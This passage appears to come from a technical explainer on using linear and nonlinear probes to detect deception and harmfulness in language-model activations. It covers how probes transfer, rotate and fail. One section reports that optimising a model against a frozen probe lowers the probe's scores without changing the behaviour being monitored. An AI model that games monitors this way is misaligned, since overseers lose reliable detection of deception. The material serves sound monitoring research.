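The gain from matching varied widely. When the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, a pair of prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In a game where the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the standard probe already had an AUROC of 0.984, and the best alternative added only 0.001.

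The average of 0.797 is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's own test results. Even if all 23 probes were equally good, some would score higher by luck, and picking the highest scorer each time would make that luck look like an improvement. The researchers also report that, on synthetic data, probes matched to a kind of deception known in advance often beat the standard one. Probes trained on each dataset did far better than either, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Each dataset therefore contained something a probe could easily detect, though it could have been a peculiarity of the dataset rather than deception.

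None of this settles whether there is one concept or several, because a probe could fail to transfer in either case. Intervening on activations could distinguish the two cases better. Suppose researchers find one direction for role-played lies and another for lies under pressure. If both directions encode the same concept interchangeably, changing an activation by a suitable amount along either should affect the model's later behaviour in the same way, in both situations. If they encode different concepts, the effects should differ. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they did not intervene on the components they found, and Kumar also only read activations. INLP counts are not enough to settle the question either, because they measure only how many successive probes can read one dataset's labels.

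The available evidence favours several related concepts over one concept with many unrelated encodings. Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another or rank its examples backwards, and they improve when trained on the kind they are tested on. But Yoo and Skapars found components that indicate some kinds share part of their encoding. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 sources of falsehoods, and these also worked on agents' hidden side tasks. A model could have a shared direction for contradicting its own beliefs as well as directions for role play, pressure or refusal, and a probe trained on one dataset would mix them.

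### A rotated direction can still work

Further training can rotate the direction that encodes a concept, even when the inputs stay the same. The effect on a probe depends on how far the direction rotates and how well separated the classes were.

Suppose the mean scores of two classes are d standard deviations apart, and both classes have equal, normally distributed noise in every direction. By the same calculation as in the earlier examples, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction between the class means turns by an angle θ, only the part along the old probe still counts, and the separation falls from d to d·cos θ. A separation of 6 standard deviations turned by 60 degrees leaves 6 × 0.5 = 3 along the old probe. The AUROC is then Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. The same turn does more harm when the classes start closer together:

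| Angle | AUROC if d = 6 | AUROC if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99999 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.9999 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 80° | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tsatsos measured both rotation and transfer in four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each base model's developer had trained it further into a chat model, and the company DeepSeek had trained it into a reasoning model by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model. Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each base model and applied it unchanged to the chat model and the reasoning model.

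The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the old probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and 0.027 on the original benchmark and by between −0.015 and 0.053 on the second. Directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts in the distilled models, so the rotation was an ordinary effect of distillation rather than specific to harmfulness.

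These probes started with a moderate margin. Their AUROCs on the base models correspond to separations of about 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations. At those separations, the formula predicts that a turn of 30 to 35 degrees would lower the old probe's AUROC by roughly 0.03 to 0.05. The successors separated the two classes slightly better than the base models did, which offset part of this loss. The old probe also kept 88 to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angle alone.

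The formula can overestimate the loss because real noise is not equal in all directions. The mean difference can therefore turn towards a direction that the probe does not use, as in the earlier example where a layer wrote a second copy of a concept. Tsatsos treats this explanation as exploratory because it rests on four model families, and the chat models did not consistently show the same pattern.

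On the original benchmark, a fresh probe trained on the successor still had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused probe. For many purposes, that gain may not justify collecting activations and training again. But the old threshold can become unsuitable even if the AUROC doesn't change. On the distilled models, the reused probes flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29 to 42% on the base models.

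The experiment covers one distillation recipe, and each probe came from only 450 prompts. Every successor also started from its base model's weights, so it began with the same coordinates. Two models trained separately from random weights don't share a starting point in this way, so a probe from one would generally not work on the other without a map between their activations.

### Frozen and fresh probes

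A probe that keeps its weights while the model changes is a frozen probe, and one trained anew on the changed model is a fresh probe. If the frozen probe fails and the fresh one succeeds, the concept is still readable but the old probe no longer reads it correctly. Sometimes only the threshold is wrong. Suppose a harmfulness probe has a threshold of 0, its scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and further training lowers all of them by 5:

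| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmful texts | 2 | −3 |
| Average score of harmless texts | −2 | −7 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Harmful texts flagged at a threshold of 0 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Harmful texts flagged at a threshold of −5 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The ranking is as good as before, but the monitor misses almost everything. Lowering the threshold to −5 fully restores the monitor's performance. Training a new probe would also solve the problem, because it sets a new constant along with the weights.

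*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a shift of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned language models using probes' scores as the training signal, and either kept the probes frozen or updated them as the model changed. Optimising a model against a fixed probe can lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect. In the harmfulness experiments, the frozen probes became unreliable because the scores of both harmful and harmless texts fell until both were on the harmless side of the threshold, although the two classes remained separable.

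The models' behaviour did improve with updated probes. Qwen3 14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.70 with a set of 16 nonlinear probes. In the other experiments, the models gave harmful answers less often, but they rarely refused outright and often produced disrupted text instead.

The researchers then trained fresh linear probes on the resulting models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer:

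| Model and concept | Before fine-tuning | After, with an updated linear probe | After, with updated nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

No value fell by more than 0.03. For harmfulness, the researchers also tried fresh probes on the models they had fine-tuned with frozen probes, and the AUROCs were almost the same, between 0.85 and 0.90. So the concept was still linearly readable even where the old monitor had stopped working.

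The probes that the researchers updated during fine-tuning turned by as much as 90 degrees from their original weights. The concept may have turned less, because probes with very different weights can still give similar scores, as Gilg and colleagues found when they compared probes for different personas. To tell how much of the change mattered, one would have to compare how the old and new probes rank the same activations.

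The two settings limit the conclusion. The models were fairly small, and fine-tuning lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty. Fine-tuning also included a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary prompts, which may have helped preserve the encoding. Longer training without that penalty could have a larger effect. In the harmfulness experiments, the models either had never learned to refuse harmful requests or had lost that ability through editing, so they are not typical of released chat models.

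The labelled texts also came from existing datasets, not from the fine-tuned models' own answers. A fresh probe that separates these texts shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless writing, or honest from dishonest writing, but not that the probe would detect the model's own decision to mislead someone. The tests for dishonesty relied mainly on lies that a prompt had requested. Probes trained on these lies transferred poorly to the set with pressure to lie even before fine-tuning, when the best AUROC was only 0.73. After fine-tuning, it was little changed, at 0.69 to 0.72.

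## Can any probe show that a concept is absent?

If a linear probe doesn't find a concept, a researcher can try a quadratic probe, then an MLP, then a larger MLP. Wherever the researcher stops, the next probe might have succeeded, as the fourth-degree polynomial did in the earlier example of erasure. A failure is therefore evidence only that the kinds of probe the researcher tried can't find the concept. To prove that the concept is absent, the researcher would have to rule out every function of the activation.

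### Information and the reader

Information theory has a measure for absence in this strict sense. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activation. For a yes/no label whose values are equally common, it is 1 bit. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation X is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

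The mutual information between the activation and the label is zero only if the two are statistically independent. But its definition assumes the best possible prediction of the label from the activation, however much computation that takes.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore the activation. The usable information, or V-information, is

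I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

For example, a probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. If the label is binary and balanced, the V-information is at least 0.85 bits for any family V that contains this probe. V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible function. *LEACE* proves that if V contains only linear probes with a logistic output, V-information is zero exactly when the classes have equal means.

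The two measures can give opposite answers about the same activations. Suppose a layer stores a single number, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often, and a recoding rearranges these values:

| Statement | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|
| honest | 1 | 2 |
| honest | 2 | 3 |
| deceptive | 3 | 1 |
| deceptive | 4 | 4 |

The number's mutual information with "deceptive" is 1 bit before and after the recoding, because each number still identifies one row of the table. Before the recoding, a linear probe with its threshold at 2.5 can get as close to 1 bit as we like. Afterwards, both classes have a mean of 2.5, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A quadratic probe can still recover the full bit, because the squared distance from 2.5 is 0.25 for honest statements and 2.25 for deceptive ones.

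Processing data can never increase its mutual information with a label, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message doesn't change its mutual information with the topic, but raises the usable information from close to zero for any realistic reader. Complexity theory also gives reason to doubt that any efficient test could detect every possible encoding.

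Even for one family of probes, a finite dataset cannot show that the usable information is exactly zero. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating it. If no probe in the family gives the true label a probability below 5%, an estimate from 10,000 examples has a 95% margin of about 0.24 bits, plus a term that grows with the family's flexibility. The actual error is often smaller than this worst-case bound, but 0.24 bits could still be a useful signal for a balanced yes/no label, which has only 1 bit in total.

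### Language models keep different inputs apart

For many concepts, we already know that the mutual information isn't zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformers almost surely give any two different prompts different final activations at the last token. Their theorem covers language models of the usual kind, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It has three main conditions:

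- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around each point. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but max(0, s) does not, because of its corner.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activations. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step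 almost never maps a region of weights that has volume to a set that has none. Since there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

Someone could still build a collision by hand, such as by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers and plain gradient descent, but developers use rounded numbers and mostly train with other optimisers such as Adam. The evidence for released models therefore comes mainly from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two activations were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

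Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly from a single layer's activations in GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens for the first position until the model reproduces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. It needs the activations at every position and a copy of the model. Recovering a whole prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

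*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because components such as normalisation can map different vectors to the same result. The models are invertible only over the inputs they receive, and the paper's practical test is whether anyone can find the inverse.

If every text has its own activation, a large enough lookup table could label each activation with any property of its text. The mutual information between the activation and that property is then as high as possible at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still there. This is correct for any concept the text determines. For something the text leaves open, such as whether its human author was lying, the activation contains as much information as the text does.

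But presence in this sense tells us very little about a model. An untrained transformer also gives different texts different activations, so its activations contain the answer to whether a novel's narrator is reliable and whether the novel's letter count is prime. It is more useful to ask how hard it is for a given kind of decoder to extract the concept.

### Unrestricted maps can find anything

A lookup table that labels every activation correctly is also a probe, but its success would show only that the activations differ. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions on the model have the same weakness if researchers may use any invertible map to find the concept, even though interventions also test how the model's own later layers respond.

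They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate variable on the way to its answer. The test then works as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record both activations at one layer.
2. Apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to both activations. Researchers train this map so that a few of its output coordinates play the role of the algorithm's variable.
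3. Replace those coordinates of the base with those of the source, undo the map, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give for the base input if its variable had the source's value.

The share of correct outputs is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Most researchers use a rotation as the alignment map, which assumes the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. The theorem requires a countable set of inputs, layers that keep different inputs apart, at every layer at least one activation that produces each output, and enough room in the network for the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, the map can in effect identify both inputs and send the mixed coordinates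 to an activation that produces the required output.

The test used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the two names appear in the same order in both halves of the text, then uses this to choose the name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear alignment map, the accuracy was 100% even on models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the structure must have come from the map.

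The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map can miss a concept the network stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map can find a concept the network never computes. No principle determines how much flexibility to allow between the two. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler nonlinear maps became sufficient, but linear maps came close to full accuracy only once training was complete. The complexity of the map required may therefore be more informative than whether any map exists.

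One reply is that a map should also work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network implements every algorithm in the minimal sense of the theorem, but argues that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new circumstances. For example, an explanation of how a model compares a price with two limits should still hold when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

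The strength of this test depends on how new the inputs are. The maps that scored 100% on untrained models did so on held-out sentences with familiar names, and the problem showed up only when the names were unfamiliar. A researcher who splits a dataset at random could therefore miss it.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve it completely either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No later weight reads the neuron, so the model behaves as before. Suppose the neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and a second coordinate makes the model choose "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive:

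| | Activation | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | (−3, −1) | is |
| The woman next to the counter | (3, −1) | is |
| The man, with the woman's projection onto the diagonal | (0, 2) | are |

The diagonal is the direction (1, 1)/√2. Copying the projection onto this direction adds (3, 3) to the man's activation. The verb changes because the intervention itself connects gender to the choice between "is" and "are", which makes it look as though the model already used gender to make that choice. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found connections of this kind in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. So a successful intervention doesn't prove that a model uses a concept.

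### Removing a concept to test its use

A different intervention removes the concept and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with INLP, which removes the directions of one probe after another. They removed several grammatical properties from the last layer of the language model BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, because the words were visible in its input.

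| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

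A linear probe could read where phrases start, but removing that information didn't harm BERT's predictions. Removing part of speech harmed them far more than removing random directions did. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct parts of speech as an extra input and retrained the readout. Accuracy rose to 97%, so the loss came mainly from the missing part-of-speech information and not from other information that INLP had removed with it.

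They also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the evidence is weaker. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions hurt word prediction almost as much.

A property can matter at one layer but not at another. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries reduced its accuracy most in the middle layers. A researcher who had tested only the last layer might have concluded that the model hardly used phrase boundaries.

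Redundancy can make a concept look unused even at the right layer. Suppose a layer stores deception twice, as u and v, each equal to 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and the model's answer depends on the sign of u + v. Setting either u or v to 0 leaves that sign, and therefore the answer, unchanged. Each test alone suggests that the model doesn't use the coordinate, although u and v normally provide half of the signal each. Only setting both to 0 shows that the answer depends on the concept.

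INLP would remove both of these copies, because they are linear and in the same activation. But it can leave nonlinear copies or copies at other token positions, and later layers can rebuild the concept from those. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. The probes' accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points when the removal was in one of the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points when it was in a later layer. So if removing a property from an early layer didn't change the model's output, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. Self-repair could also hide some of the damage.

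Correlated properties cause the opposite difficulty, because information about a concept can remain after its own direction is erased. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, consider an invented corpus in which 70% of the verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk". One direction encodes whether the verb is singular or plural, and another encodes which verb it is. Erasing the number direction leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number intact, because "go" is always singular and "walk" is always plural in this corpus. Removing this information would also require erasing the verb's identity, which could itself make the model's predictions fail.

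Guerner and colleagues solve this by measuring the information as if the two parts of the activation varied independently. This includes combinations that never occur in the corpus, such as a plural "go". Erasing the direction for number is enough by that measure. Where possible, an experimenter can get a similar benefit by using texts in which the concept varies separately from the features that usually accompany it.

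A linear probe doing no better than chance does not show that the model cannot be using the information, although Elazar and colleagues write that this follows for a probe. BlueDot's classifier, for example, predicted "country" accurately from a layer where a linear probe could not detect it.

### After a linear probe finds nothing

Suppose a linear probe for deception has an AUROC of 0.50 on 100 deceptive and 100 honest held-out texts. The standard error is about 0.04, so the probe's true AUROC could be as high as 0.58. More test examples would narrow that range, but they would not show whether a different probe could succeed. The following steps test the main alternatives to "the concept isn't there":

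1. Run a positive control. Add a small known vector to the activations of a random half of the texts, and train the same kind of probe to identify that half. If it fails, the data or the training method are inadequate, and the original result is uninformative. If it succeeds even with weak signals along several different directions, a linear signal for deception of similar strength is unlikely.

2. Try other labels, as with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT, or train separate probes on subsets of the data, such as each speaker or type of task. If the separate probes work but their weights point in opposite directions, the model probably represents a related variable, and the original label combines it with something else.

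3. Try other layers and tokens. A success elsewhere shows that the concept is linearly readable in the model, and that the first probe was in the wrong place. When trying many places, choose the best one on validation data and test it on new data, because one of several hundred useless probes will look good by luck.

4. Use more varied training data if the probe works only on texts like its training set. If varied examples fix the failure on kinds of text that remain absent from training, the activations contained a more general signal all along. If they don't, either there is no common linear signal or the training set still lacks the variation that would reveal it.

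5. Train a fresh probe if the failed one came from an earlier version of the model and a new threshold doesn't repair it. If only the fresh probe ranks examples well, the encoding has changed. If both fail on texts where the old probe used to work, the concept has become harder for linear probes to read, though it may still be present in another form.

6. Train a low-degree nonlinear probe, such as a quadratic with one product, and compare it with a linear probe trained on the same examples. Train it on random labels as well, as in a control task. If it reads deception well and the random labels poorly, a product or a distance in the activations probably carries the concept, although the probe may have combined separate concepts itself. If it reads both well, it may have memorised words or prompt templates. If it reads neither, that counts against a simple nonlinear encoding only if the probe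 can find a planted signal of the same form.

7. Intervene. If an earlier step found an encoding, change or remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does with random directions. Test several layers, since Billa found that adding a mean difference to Gemma 2 2B's activations had little effect on its answers at middle layers but changed them at late ones. If no step found an encoding, copy the whole activation between two texts that differ as little as possible except in the concept. A change in behaviour that fits the concept suggests that the activation carries it in a form the probes missed, although the copy also transfers any other difference between the texts. If nothing changes, the model may not use the concept at that position, or other positions may carry it too.

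If every step fails, the evidence supports only a limited conclusion, such as "linear and simple quadratic probes cannot read deception from these layers and tokens, unless the signal is weaker than our controls could detect". The model's behaviour can still contradict any broader claim. If its answers reliably depend on whether a statement is deceptive, and the deceptive and non-deceptive statements are otherwise alike, every layer's activations must carry that difference somewhere across the token positions, because the model computes its answers from them.
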